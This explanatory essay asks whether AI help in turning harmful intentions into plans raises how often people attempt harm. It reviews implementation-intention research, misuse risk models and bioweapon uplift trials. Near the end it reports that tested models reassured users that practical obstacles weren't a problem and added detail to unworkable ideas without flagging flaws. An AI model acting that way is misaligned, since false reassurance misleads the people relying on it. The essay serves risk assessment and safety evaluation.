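# Whether planning help from AI makes people more likely to act on harmful intentions

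## The steps between wanting to do harm and doing it

Companies and governments that test AI models for deliberate misuse mostly look at whether a model will provide dangerous information, and whether a person can carry out a dangerous task better with the model than with a search engine. These tests don't cover whether someone who wants to do harm, and has some idea how, goes on to try. Most people who think about hurting someone never do. In experiments on ordinary goals such as exercising, psychologists have found that people who decide in advance when, where and how they will act follow through more often. A chatbot can write a plan of that kind in seconds. Its help might therefore make people more likely to act on what they already want, largely apart from any facts or skills it gives them.

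### Intentions and what becomes of them

A goal intention is a decision to pursue an outcome ("I intend to get fit") that leaves open when, where and how. An if-then plan, which psychologists also call an implementation intention, ties a specific cue to a specific response, such as "if I get home before six, I will go for a run." *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015), a textbook chapter on health behaviour, describes the plan as subordinate to the goal, since a plan only makes sense if it serves something the person has already decided to pursue. But people can have a goal for years without forming a plan.

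The intention-behaviour gap is the difference between what people say they intend to do and what they then do. In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran pooled ten earlier reviews, covering 422 studies and 82,107 people, in which researchers recorded what people intended and later checked what they had done. On average, intentions accounted for 28% of the variance in behaviour, which is a strong relationship by the standards of psychology. In a study of exercise, for example, this would mean that people's stated intentions accounted for a little over a quarter of the differences in how much they exercised. The 28% is the square of the average correlation, which Sheeran and Webb (2016) give as 0.53 in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*. A newer review, *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), reports a lower average correlation of 0.42 across 465 studies, or about 18%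 of the variance.

When people's intentions and actions differ, it is usually because they didn't do something they intended to do. In studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, a median of 47% of people who intended to act didn't. Among people who intended not to act, only 7% acted anyway.

Correlations like these can't show that intentions cause behaviour. Someone who already runs three times a week will intend to keep running and will keep running, and habit may explain both. Webb and Sheeran (2006) addressed this problem in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* by collecting 47 experiments that had randomly assigned people to a control group or to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. They then compared how the two groups behaved afterwards.

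These results are usually reported as an effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. (A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical individual sits from the group's average.) A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.36 means the average person in the treated group scores higher than about 64% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In the 47 experiments, intentions changed by 0.66 and behaviour by only 0.36. Later reviews cited by Conner and Norman also found that behaviour changed less than intentions, though the gap varied. In 11 experiments on physical activity, intentions changed by 0.45 and behaviour by just 0.15. In 25 experiments on physical activity or healthy eating, the figures were 0.64 and 0.41.

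The 2006 review also covered 15 experiments that barely changed intentions (0.07), yet behaviour still shifted by 0.20. Even in the main set, changes in intention explained only part of the change in behaviour. Conner and Norman suggest that other mechanisms were at work, such as people becoming more confident that they could carry out the behaviour. If something similar holds for harmful acts, help from an AI could bring a person closer to acting without increasing their desire for the outcome.

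Prestwich and colleagues suspect that intentions fail for three reasons. Some aren't viable, because the person lacks the ability, resources or opportunity. Others lose out to whatever else is going on. In one study, 70% of the participants who had meant to do a breast self-examination but didn't do one said they forgot. And sometimes people never work out what they would do or when, so they miss a good opportunity or don't know how to use it. An if-then plan most obviously helps with this last problem, while instructions and skills help make an intention viable.

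Nearly all of this evidence comes from people pursuing goals that they and those around them approve of. A person contemplating an assault has to reckon with the law, a victim who may resist, and possibly their own conscience. The December 2025 paper *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* follows harmful ideas from conception to execution, and notes that violent thoughts rarely lead to violent acts and that revenge fantasies are far more common than revenge. It also reports that people who score higher on tests of inventing harmful schemes say they behave that way only slightly more often, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.36, or 2% to 13% of the variance. But a fantasy isn't a goal intention, and a person who enjoys imagining revenge may not have decided to take it. The more useful number would be how often people who have decided to do harm go on to do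 it, and these findings don't measure that.

Whether people act on an intention probably also depends on how long they hold it. In one study in Conner and Norman's review, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were relatively stable, and at 0.27 among people whose intentions were less stable. A grievance held for a year and a flash of rage might produce the same answers on a questionnaire, but they would probably lead to quite different behaviour.

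### The chain from intention to act

The expected number of harmful acts in some period is a product of three numbers:

**harmful acts = people with the intention × attempt rate × chance of success**

The attempt rate is the share of people holding an intention who try to carry it out in that period. AI could in principle affect all three terms. For instance, it might talk people into intentions they didn't have, but that is a question about persuasion. The question here is what happens once someone already has the intention. There are three kinds of help to distinguish.

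Information access is whether a person can get the facts they need. Much existing safety testing focuses on this, especially red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to produce forbidden material. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that such exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, without testing whether anyone could use it, and that testers rarely check what a motivated person could have done with ordinary web search. Information access matters only to the extent that it changes one of the terms in the chain, usually the chance of success, because it is not a term itself.

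Capability uplift is the increase in how well a person can do a task with AI, compared with using only the tools they already had. Vaccaro and colleagues want to make it the standard measure, and express it as a ratio, U, of performance with AI to performance without it. A U of 5 means that people do five times as well. For someone who could do nothing unaided, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a warning flag in itself. Capability uplift affects the chance that an attempt succeeds. Trials that measure it ask every participant to do the task, so everyone in both groups is already trying, and the trials can't detect any effect AI has on the attempt rate.

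Behavioural uplift is the increase in follow-through that AI help causes while the person's information stays the same. Follow-through means starting an intended act and persisting with it, whether or not it succeeds. Behavioural uplift therefore mainly raises the attempt rate, but it can also raise the chance of success, since some people fail only because they give up halfway.

Behavioural uplift is how much more likely a person is to act on a harmful intention after getting help turning it into a plan, compared with someone who knows the same things but had no such help. The definition holds knowledge constant because people are more willing to try things they expect to succeed at, so an AI that makes someone more capable may also make them more likely to start. Skill, or a belief in one's skill, would cause that increase, and withholding the skill would remove it.

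In practice, lacking the ability to do something is easy to confuse with never getting round to it. A commentary published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that dangerous information is often online already and that people lack a bridge from having it to acting on it. It draws a comparison with "vibe coders", people with little programming knowledge who can now build an app by describing it to an AI model. Some of them could never have built the app without AI, while others could have learned enough in a few weekends but never did, and the finished app doesn't show which was the case.

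*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift poorly defined and recommends studying how AI changes people's behaviour rather than running a single yes-or-no test of whether uplift occurred. The behaviour in question is how volunteers work with their tools once they are in the laboratory, which doesn't show whether they would have gone there unprompted.

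### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people hold some harmful intention. In a given year, 2% of them try to carry it out, and 10% of those who try succeed.

| Scenario | People who try | Chance of success | Harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| AI doubles the chance of success | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| AI raises the attempt rate to 3% | 300 | 10% | 30 |
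| AI does both | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| AI raises the attempt rate to 3%, but the extra 100 people succeed less often | 300 | 10% for 200 people, 5% for 100 | 25 |

Because the terms multiply, raising two of them together adds more acts than the sum of raising each alone. Doubling the success rate adds 20 acts and raising attempts adds 10, but doing both adds 40. If a capability trial correctly found U = 2, an evaluator would expect 40 acts, but there would be 60 if attempts also rose. If the trial found no uplift, the evaluator would expect 20 acts, but there might be 30.

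The last row is there because the extra 100 people aren't a random sample. Without help they would not have tried, and whatever stopped them, such as half-heartedness or disorganisation, may also make them less likely to succeed. If they succeed half as often as the others, they add 5 acts instead of 10. If AI also doubles everyone's chance of success, the total is 50 instead of 60. Behavioural uplift could therefore do less damage than simple multiplication suggests, even if it is real.

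Capability uplift that doubles the chance of success cuts the number of failed attempts from 180 to 160, while behavioural uplift that increases the attempt rate raises it to 270 or 275. A rise in clumsy, unsuccessful attempts would therefore fit behavioural uplift better than capability uplift, although an increase in the number of people with the intention would also produce one.

A small increase in people's readiness to act could raise the share who try from 2% to 3%. If readiness follows a bell curve and only the top 2% are ready enough to try, shifting everybody upward by 0.17 standard deviations would be enough. That is less than half the change in behaviour that Webb and Sheeran found, and a shift of their full 0.36 would raise the share to about 4.5%. Effects measured on exercise and diet may not carry over to violence or fraud, but when so few people act to begin with, even a modest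 effect would matter.

### How risk models handle the attempt rate

Analysts who estimate the risk from AI misuse already use chains like this one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. It estimates actors and attempts separately because AI could both increase the incentive to attack and speed attacks up. But "attempts per actor" counts only how often an attacker tries, so the number of actors covers both the intention to attack and the decision to act on it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar equation, in which a single factor covers the extra volume of attacks that AI makes possible.

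*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to Murray and colleagues' paper, applied their method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Current AI raised the estimated risk in seven of them. All four factors contributed and none dominated, which suggests that looking at success alone would miss a fair amount of the increase. But this is weak evidence about what attackers do, because in this method experts estimate each factor from the hardest benchmark task an AI can solve. The study also advises against relying on the exact numbers.

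*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) comes closer to isolating the attempt rate. Its model has a separate term for the share of capable people who would try in a given year, counting only those who put in at least a month of effort. In the scenario with strong AI help, Righetti doubles this rate for everyone except specialists, reasoning that more people might be willing to try if they knew AI had greatly improved their odds. The doubling is a judgement call, and he expects this term to be harder to estimate than the others. Because the increase depends on people's expectations of success, it is an effect of capability uplift on the attempt rate, and the model doesn't include behavioural uplift in the strict sense.

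*Harnessing Harm* (d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on creativity, argues that AI can assist people at every stage of a harmful idea, from framing the problem to planning how to carry it out. But helping someone with one stage doesn't necessarily cause them to reach the next, and views differ on whether planning help leads to action. One view is that it does, because someone with a concrete plan is more likely to start than someone with only a wish. Another is that a lack of knowledge and skill holds people back, so AI is dangerous chiefly to the extent that it supplies them. A third is that motive, restraint and opportunity decide who acts, and that a better plan makes little difference to someone who doesn't want the outcome enough, can't bring themselves to do it or never gets the chance.

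## The case that planning help makes people act

D'Amato and colleagues think the last stage at which AI could help someone with a harmful idea is planning how to carry it out. If most harmful intentions end at that stage, help with a plan could matter more than another idea or fact.

The evidence that plans lead to action comes from experiments on ordinary goals, such as getting a flu shot, voting, eating better and going to the gym. None of these experiments studied harmful intentions.

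The strongest argument that planning help makes people act starts from the fact that many people who intend to do something never do it, even though they know how and still want to. Making a specific plan raises the share who act, without making them want the outcome more or teaching them much. Nothing in the psychology of planning seems to depend on whether the goal is a good one, so a chatbot that turns a harmful intention into a specific plan should raise the attempt rate too. Nobody has tested whether planning has the same effect for good and bad goals, and the claim that it does is plausible largely because of how plans are thought to work.

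### How an if-then plan works

*Changing Behavior Using the Model of Action Phases* (Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran) describes four phases on the way to a goal. People weigh up a wish, plan how to pursue it, act, and then judge how it went. They decide to go ahead between the weighing and the planning, and an if-then plan belongs after that decision.

Take the runner whose plan is "if I get home before six, I will go for a run." Making the plan does three things:

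1. The cue becomes easier to notice. Getting home at half past five now stands out as the moment to run, where before it was just an early evening.
2. The response becomes linked to the cue. The runner doesn't have to work out what to do with the free hour.
3. Action starts with less deliberation. In experiments, people with if-then plans respond faster when the cue appears, and they don't need to consciously decide again at that moment.

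Someone with a goal but no plan has to remember the goal, spot a good opportunity and decide to begin, and can reconsider at each step. These chances to reconsider are a nuisance for someone who wants to take up running, but they may be a large part of what stops someone who intends to hurt another person.

Keller and colleagues distinguish the "why" of a goal from the "how". People need reasons before they decide to pursue a goal, and a way to carry out the decision afterward. A plan can change what someone does when the time comes to act without changing how much they want the outcome.

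Experimenters try to isolate the effect of planning by giving two groups the same goal and asking only one of them to plan. Keller and colleagues stress that both groups also share much of the relevant knowledge, which makes the comparison close to a test of behavioural uplift. The test isn't always perfect, because a plan can also contain useful advice. In their example, people taking a maths test plan to move on to the next item as soon as they have solved one, which is also a tip about how to take tests.

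Plans may also help in less automatic ways. Rogers, Milkman and colleagues, in *Beyond good intentions* (2015), argue that working out the logistics makes people less likely to procrastinate or to underestimate how long something will take. Breaking a definite commitment also feels uncomfortable, especially when someone else knows about it. Whether telling a chatbot creates the same pressure as telling a spouse is an open question. Rogers and colleagues add that people with strong intentions often plan too little because they assume their motivation will be enough. If so, even determined people could benefit from a prompt to plan.

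Planning may also make people less willing to reconsider. In the experiments that Keller and colleagues review, some participants listed the steps towards a personal project they had already decided on, and wrote down when, where and how they would take each one. Others weighed the pros and cons of something they hadn't decided. Afterwards the planners were less open to new information than the others, less impartial about pros and cons, and more persistent when a task got difficult. They also took more risks in a game where each pump of a balloon added to its value but might burst it. These effects appeared even in tasks unrelated to the original project. A long session spent planning a harmful act might therefore weaken second thoughts about it. However, some of the difference may come from deliberation making people careful, since Keller and colleagues describe the participants who had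 deliberated as too cautious in the balloon game.

If-then plans can also help people manage their feelings. People with a spider phobia who planned "if I see a spider, then I will remain calm and relaxed" reacted with less fear. So a plan might help someone held back by nerves. In other experiments, people who planned to stop and think when a certain situation arose were better at resisting unwanted impulses and habits.

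### The tetanus study

The classic demonstration is Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*. The researchers urged university students to get tetanus shots, varying how frightening the message was and whether it included a specific plan for getting the shot.

According to Rogers and colleagues, the researchers encouraged the students without a plan, who were Yale seniors, to get the shot, and told them how effective it was and that it was available on campus. Only 3% got it. The researchers encouraged the other students in the same way, but also asked them to look over their weekly schedules and pick a time to stop by the health centre. They gave these students a list of the times when shots were available and a campus map with the health centre marked. In this group, 28% got the shot.

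Frightening the students gave them more favourable attitudes to the shot and stronger intentions to have it, but didn't make them more likely to go. Hingson (1974), in *Obtaining Optimal Attendance at Mass Immunization Programs*, describes a similar result at two Californian universities, where students who received frightening messages said they were more willing to get the shot but were no more likely to do so. So few of those students got the shot that Hingson calls the results suggestive at best. Still, Leventhal and colleagues' experiment separates intention from action unusually clearly, because the plan, unlike fear, changed what students did.

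The plan wasn't enough by itself. Leventhal and colleagues found that no one acted without some arousal, though raising it further made no difference. And 72% of the students who received the specific instructions still didn't go.

It is less clear how much of the jump from 3% to 28% came from planning. Seniors had spent years on the campus, so most presumably knew where the health centre was, but the list of times may have been new to them, and even a map of a familiar place might have helped. In *Increasing influenza vaccination rates via low cost messaging interventions*, Baskin (2018) tested changes to an email about flu shots that went to more than 30,000 employees. Adding a map to the vaccination centres raised vaccination rates, while incentives and warnings about the effects of not having the shot didn't. None of the changes asked anyone to make a plan. The map and timetable in the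 tetanus study could therefore have caused some of the increase that people usually credit to the plan. It would also be hard to separate the effect of planning from the effect of information in a chatbot's plan, which would usually mix useful facts with advice on when and in what order to act.

### Trials that gave both groups the same facts

Later trials better separate the effect of planning from the effect of information. Sheeran and Orbell (2000), in *Using implementation intentions to increase attendance for cervical cancer screening*, recruited 114 women at a medical practice in rural England. Half of them wrote down when, where and how they would make an appointment. Both groups were equally motivated to attend, but 92% of the women who made plans went for screening, compared with 69% of the others. Having put off screening before also made less difference to attendance among the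 women who made plans.

Rogers and colleagues review three much larger trials. In one, before the 2008 Democratic primary in Pennsylvania, Rogers and David Nickerson randomly assigned 287,000 people to receive no call, an ordinary call encouraging them to vote, or the same call with added questions about when they would vote, where they would be coming from and how they would get to the polling place. Turnout was 42.9% among people who received no call. The ordinary call raised it by 2.0 percentage points, and the call with planning questions raised it by 4.1. The questions seemed to work best for people who were the only eligible voter in their household. These people probably had not yet discussed with anyone how they would get to the polling place.

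Milkman and colleagues ran a trial with more than 3,000 employees of a company that offered free flu shots at work. Every employee received a letter with the dates, times and place. Some letters also had a box where employees could write the date and time they planned to go. Nobody else saw what they wrote. Uptake was 33% without the box and 37% with it. Where the clinic was open for only one day, the figures were 30% and 38%.

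In the third trial, nearly 12,000 employees who were overdue for a colonoscopy received a reminder with a sticky note attached. Some of the notes had blank lines for the doctor, clinic and date. About seven months later, 7.2% of the people who got those lines had been tested, compared with 6.2% of those whose note was completely blank. The prompt helped most among people at greater risk of forgetting, such as older adults and parents.

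The flu and colonoscopy trials are better evidence for behavioural uplift than the tetanus study, although their effects were much smaller. In the flu trial, the box for writing down a time gave people no new facts about vaccination, so the extra shots almost certainly came from the prompt to plan.

### From effect sizes to follow-through

Reviews that pool many experiments report larger effects. *Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests and found an average d of 0.65. Keller and colleagues pooled six reviews, including that one, and got 0.54. The six reviews' averages ranged from 0.24 to 0.99, depending partly on the kind of behaviour and the participants.

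The largest review is *The when and how of planning* by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), which covers 642 tests. Average effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 across thoughts, feelings and behaviour. They were larger when plans had an if-then format, when participants were highly motivated, and when they rehearsed the link between cue and response (which is different from imagining the act itself). A conversation with a chatbot could easily meet all three conditions. A person who asks for help with a plan is probably already motivated, and the chatbot can put the plan in if-then form and go over it as often as the person likes. But studies with motivated participants may also differ from other studies in many other ways, so these patterns are less certain than the finding that plans help on average.

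To see what these numbers mean for follow-through, they have to be converted into the share of people who act. A common formula is:

**odds ratio = exp(πd/√3)**

The odds of acting are the chance that someone acts divided by the chance that they don't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. The odds ratio is the number by which the plan multiplies those odds. The formula assumes that people's readiness to act follows a logistic curve, which looks like a bell curve with somewhat fatter tails. The constant comes from the standard deviation of that curve, which is π/√3, or about 1.81.

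For d = 0.65, the exponent is 1.81 × 0.65, or about 1.18, and the odds ratio is about 3.25. If half of the people would have acted anyway, the odds of acting rise from 1 to 3.25, and the share who act rises from 50% to 3.25/4.25, or about 76%. For d = 0.36, the change in behaviour when experimenters strengthened people's intentions, the share rises to about 66%. By these figures, a plan has a larger effect than a stronger intention, but the comparison is loose because the two sets of experiments covered different behaviours and used different methods.

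The baseline rate of acting on harmful intentions is probably much lower. If 2% of people would have acted anyway, a d of 0.65 raises the share to about 6.2%, and a d of 0.36 raises it to 3.8%. Assuming a bell curve instead would give 4.5% for a d of 0.36, so the estimate depends noticeably on the choice of curve when few people act. Even a d of 0.10 would raise the share to 2.4%, or one extra attempt for every five that would have happened anyway.

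### Big effects in small trials

There are good reasons to doubt that the true effect is as large as 0.65. One is that Sheeran and Orbell's planning exercise had no significant effect in a later study of cervical screening. Wilding, Wighton and colleagues (2023), in *A randomised controlled trial of volitional and motivational interventions*, report that Walsh tried the exercise in 2005 with Irish women who had missed earlier screenings, and only 18% of them attended. Planning may not have helped because the women had little wish to go.

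Wilding and colleagues then ran their own trial with 14,466 women in the north of England. Some received a sheet for drawing lines between possible obstacles and ways of dealing with them, which amounts to making if-then plans. After 16 weeks, 40.3% of women who received only this sheet had attended, compared with 40.9% of those who received only the usual invitation. A wave of COVID-19 during the trial may have kept many women away, but it could have hidden a benefit from planning only if it affected one group more than the other.

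The same formula can be run backwards to put the trials on a common scale. The figures for d below are approximate.

| Trial | Acted without planning help | Acted with planning help | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetanus shots (with map and timetable) | 3% | 28% | 1.40 |
| Cervical screening, 114 women | 69% | 92% | 0.91 |
| Flu shots, one-day clinics | 30% | 38% | 0.20 |
| Flu shots, all clinics | 33% | 37% | 0.10 |
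| Colonoscopy | 6.2% | 7.2% | 0.09 |
| Voting, compared with the ordinary call | 44.9% | 47.0% | 0.05 |
| Cervical screening, mailed sheet | 40.9% | 40.3% | -0.01 |

The effects in the large trials are 0.2 or less, well below the averages in the reviews. Publication bias could produce this pattern. Results from small trials vary a lot by chance, and if researchers and journals are more likely to publish the striking ones, the published average will be too high. Pooling more published studies doesn't correct the bias, and it can make the inflated average look more certain because the margin of error shrinks as the sample grows.

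But the large trials may also understate what a plan can do for someone who actually makes one. Many people who receive a letter throw it away, and some never intended to go. The women in Sheeran and Orbell's study filled in a questionnaire and wrote out their plans, and someone who asks a chatbot to help them plan is more like them than like the average recipient of a mailing. Planning has also had an effect in a large trial. Keller and colleagues cite one with about 30,000 people in which if-then planning raised the odds of completing a bowel cancer screening test by 17%, which is again a d of about 0.09.

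For people who want the outcome and take the planning seriously, the effect is probably bigger than in the mailings and smaller than in the 2006 review. That range is wide and covers only ordinary goals.

### One-off and repeated acts

Planning has had its weakest effect on exercise. Bélanger-Gravel and colleagues reviewed studies of planning for physical activity in 2013 and found an average d of 0.31, about half the 2006 figure. An effect of that size would raise a 50% follow-through rate to about 64%. Their review is one of the six that Keller and colleagues pooled.

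Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, found no benefit from planning workouts among 877 members of a private gym. One group chose the days and times at which they would work out over the next two weeks, while the other recorded when they had worked out over the previous two. The planners then checked in at the gym 2.3 times on average and the others 2.6 times. After adjusting for differences such as past attendance, the researchers could rule out an increase of more than about 2%.

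The planners were more than twice as likely to come on a day they had planned as on a day they hadn't. They had planned about seven visits each, three times as many as they made. Their plans predicted when they would come but didn't make them come more often. A detailed plan for a harmful act could likewise match what the person did, even if they would have done it anyway.

Defenders of planning can reply that people go to the gym repeatedly, while voting and getting a flu shot are one-off acts. Carrera and colleagues suggest several reasons why this difference might matter. People who exercise already have routines, and a plan may only describe them. A planned visit can replace one they would have made on another day. And someone who misses Tuesday's workout can go on Wednesday, so no single opportunity feels urgent. The flu-shot trial fits this last explanation, since the prompt worked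 best where the clinic was open for only one day.

This division has exceptions, though. The mailed sheet for cervical screening concerned a single appointment, and it failed, while some repeated behaviours do respond to planning. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer (2005) cite a study in which plans helped people take a daily supplement. Keller and colleagues describe a trial in which teenage women from deprived backgrounds made plans about contraception, and their pregnancy rate over the next two years was 42% lower than in the comparison group. Perhaps plans help when they pick out a definite moment to act that the person would otherwise let pass. A daily pill can have such a moment, but an open-ended resolution to exercise more may not.

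### Which kind of act a harmful act resembles

Some harmful acts are like getting a flu shot at a one-day clinic. A person who wants to confront someone at a particular event has one opportunity, at a known time and place, and will miss it if they hesitate. If plans make any kind of violence more likely, the field trials suggest it would be this kind. A fraud that takes daily effort for months is more like going to the gym. An assault in a sudden rage resembles neither, because there is no time to plan.

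Many of the acts that worry people most end in a single event but require weeks of preparation. Rogers and colleagues report that planning prompts are less useful for tasks with many separate steps. Their example is writing a will, which involves collecting documents and seeing a lawyer several times. A family emergency or a missing form can easily interrupt the process. This suggests that a one-time prompt would do little to help someone carry out an elaborate plot. But they also recommend breaking complex tasks into pieces that a person can finish in one sitting, and chatbots are good at that. Unlike a prompt printed in a letter, a chatbot can also revise the plan after a setback. This kind of help might well have a larger effect than the prompts in the field trials, but those trials didn't test it.

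Specific plans also have drawbacks for the planner. People who have settled on a particular moment can fail to take an unexpected earlier opportunity, and making several plans at once can discourage people. A detailed plan could delay the act for some people with harmful intentions.

A more serious problem for the argument is that much of the benefit in these trials seems to come from helping people remember. The colonoscopy prompt worked best for people who were likely to forget, and flu shots are also easy to forget. Few people who want revenge forget about it. They are more likely to hold back because they are afraid, unsure or ashamed, or because they can't go through with it when they see the other person. Planning might weaken some of these restraints, since it seems to make people less open to second thoughts and can reduce fear in people with a phobia. But that evidence comes from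 laboratory tasks and studies of people who fear spiders, and it is much more limited than the evidence on getting people to keep appointments.

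## The case that missing knowledge and skill hold people back

Everyone in the planning experiments could already do what they were planning, such as getting a flu shot or voting, which take no training. But some harmful acts are so difficult that almost nobody could carry them out, however much they wanted to and however carefully they planned. On this view, that difficulty has kept the worst attacks rare, and AI is dangerous mainly because it could supply the missing knowledge and skill.

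In *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, a GNET commentary, Klempner (2026) argues that a lack of capability has historically held extremists back more than a lack of motivation, because planning and carrying out a mass-casualty attack takes expertise. Klempner's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had money and plenty of motivation but still failed often, which Klempner blames on a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by doing something and find hard to write down. A chatbot might be able to tell people what they did wrong, which a manual can't do.

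Aum's failures show how a lack of skill hinders people who are already trying to cause harm, but not how many others never tried because they lacked the skill.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a similar argument in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and a website can't help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. A sufficiently advanced AI model could pick out the reliable information and help the person get past the obstacle.

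AI companies have built this view into their safety frameworks, which set out the model abilities that would call for extra precautions. Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace what Anthropic calls "the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to developing new weapons of this kind. Both thresholds concern what people could do with the model if they tried, not whether the model makes them more likely to try.

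### Difficulty and giving up

Someone who holds this view can still accept that many would-be attackers give up. Klempner claims that each time the effort needed to advance a plot doubles, roughly half of the people involved drop out. In other words:

**share who carry on = (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of times the effort has doubled**

Each doubling of effort halves the number of people who carry on, so if a plot turns out to need eight times the expected effort, one person in eight is left. By the same rule, an AI that halved the effort would double the number who carry on. Klempner adds that every failure multiplies the effort, so an AI that prevents failures also keeps people from quitting.

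Klempner doesn't describe any data behind this rule, and the effort that goes into secret plots seems too hard to measure to support such a neat number. The direction is still plausible, and if it is right, missing skill lowers both the chance of success and the number of people who persist. An AI that kept someone going by solving a technical problem would be providing capability uplift, but someone who only counted how many people carried on couldn't tell this apart from the effect of a good plan.

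Klempner also thinks AI can act as a partner and mentor to people who plot alone. He cites a study of lone actors in terrorist plots and attacks between 1990 and 2012, which classed 52.9% as socially isolated. But mentors encourage people as well as answering technical questions. Encouragement might keep an isolated person going even if it taught them nothing, which would be behavioural uplift.

### Trials of written plans

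If people mainly lack knowledge and skill, giving them a good AI model should make them much better at hard tasks. Researchers test this with human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform with and without AI. In several studies, participants wrote a plan and experts graded it.

In 2023 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran an exercise in which people planned biological attacks on paper, some with the help of AI models and others with only the internet. The two groups' plans showed no statistically significant difference. The result is now mostly of historical interest, since models improved a great deal over the next two years.

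Anthropic later ran similar trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, while the other group could also use Claude without its normal safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 paid contractors, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with access to the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes.

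Outsiders can't easily judge how much higher a score must be to cause concern. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a critique by an independent research group, points out that Anthropic hadn't published its grading rubric. Anthropic had also set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people with only the internet. It put that baseline at 25%, which makes the threshold 125%, and Epoch AI couldn't tell whether a score that high was possible.

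The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report Anthropic published alongside the model in April 2026, gives more detail about a trial. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write out a difficult laboratory procedure from start to finish. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. The 12 people who worked with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the 10 who worked with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group, and nobody in the trial wrote a complete procedure.

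With groups this small, the exact figures don't mean much. In an earlier trial, 10 people using a still older model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group using its successor. They had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. The extra day may have helped, or the difference may have been chance.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the procedure five times without a human partner, and these attempts averaged 4.0 failures, so the model did about as well alone as it did with a biologist. If a model can write the document by itself, the document's grade is poor evidence of how determined the person who asked for it is. Anthropic emphasises that even a perfect score would leave a significant "protocol-to-execution gap", because the work is hard for experts too.

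In a separate trial, 10 biologists had up to 16 hours with the same model to write a detailed plan for a biological catastrophe. The graders didn't consider any plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model's responses sometimes added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out its flaws.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, has some of the best evidence that AI can substitute for expertise. Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled at using AI models, and gave each team 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams had a specialist in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had a specialist. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task said it would have been impossible without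 the model.

Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for help with weapons were less impressed. The biologists' median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means that the model saved them meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic can't say with full confidence whether the model passes CB-1, so it treats the model as if it does. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, and in November 2026 it concluded the same about a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability ahead of time.

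The testers observed that Mythos 5.1 tended to start with optimistic plans and to reassure users that practical obstacles weren't a problem, backing down only when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors than users who didn't. A novice might therefore come away confident in a plan that doesn't work, which could raise the attempt rate without raising the chance of success. The problem may be smaller in the public version, because many of the testers used a version without the usual safeguards, which Anthropic suspects is more prone to it.

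### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 tested how much AI helps beginners with biology. They produced very different results.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult computer-based biology problems. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked under only one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, and the true figure plausibly lies between 2.6 and 6.9.

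Zhang and colleagues also had expert scores for four of their eight sets of problems, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied hands-on work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

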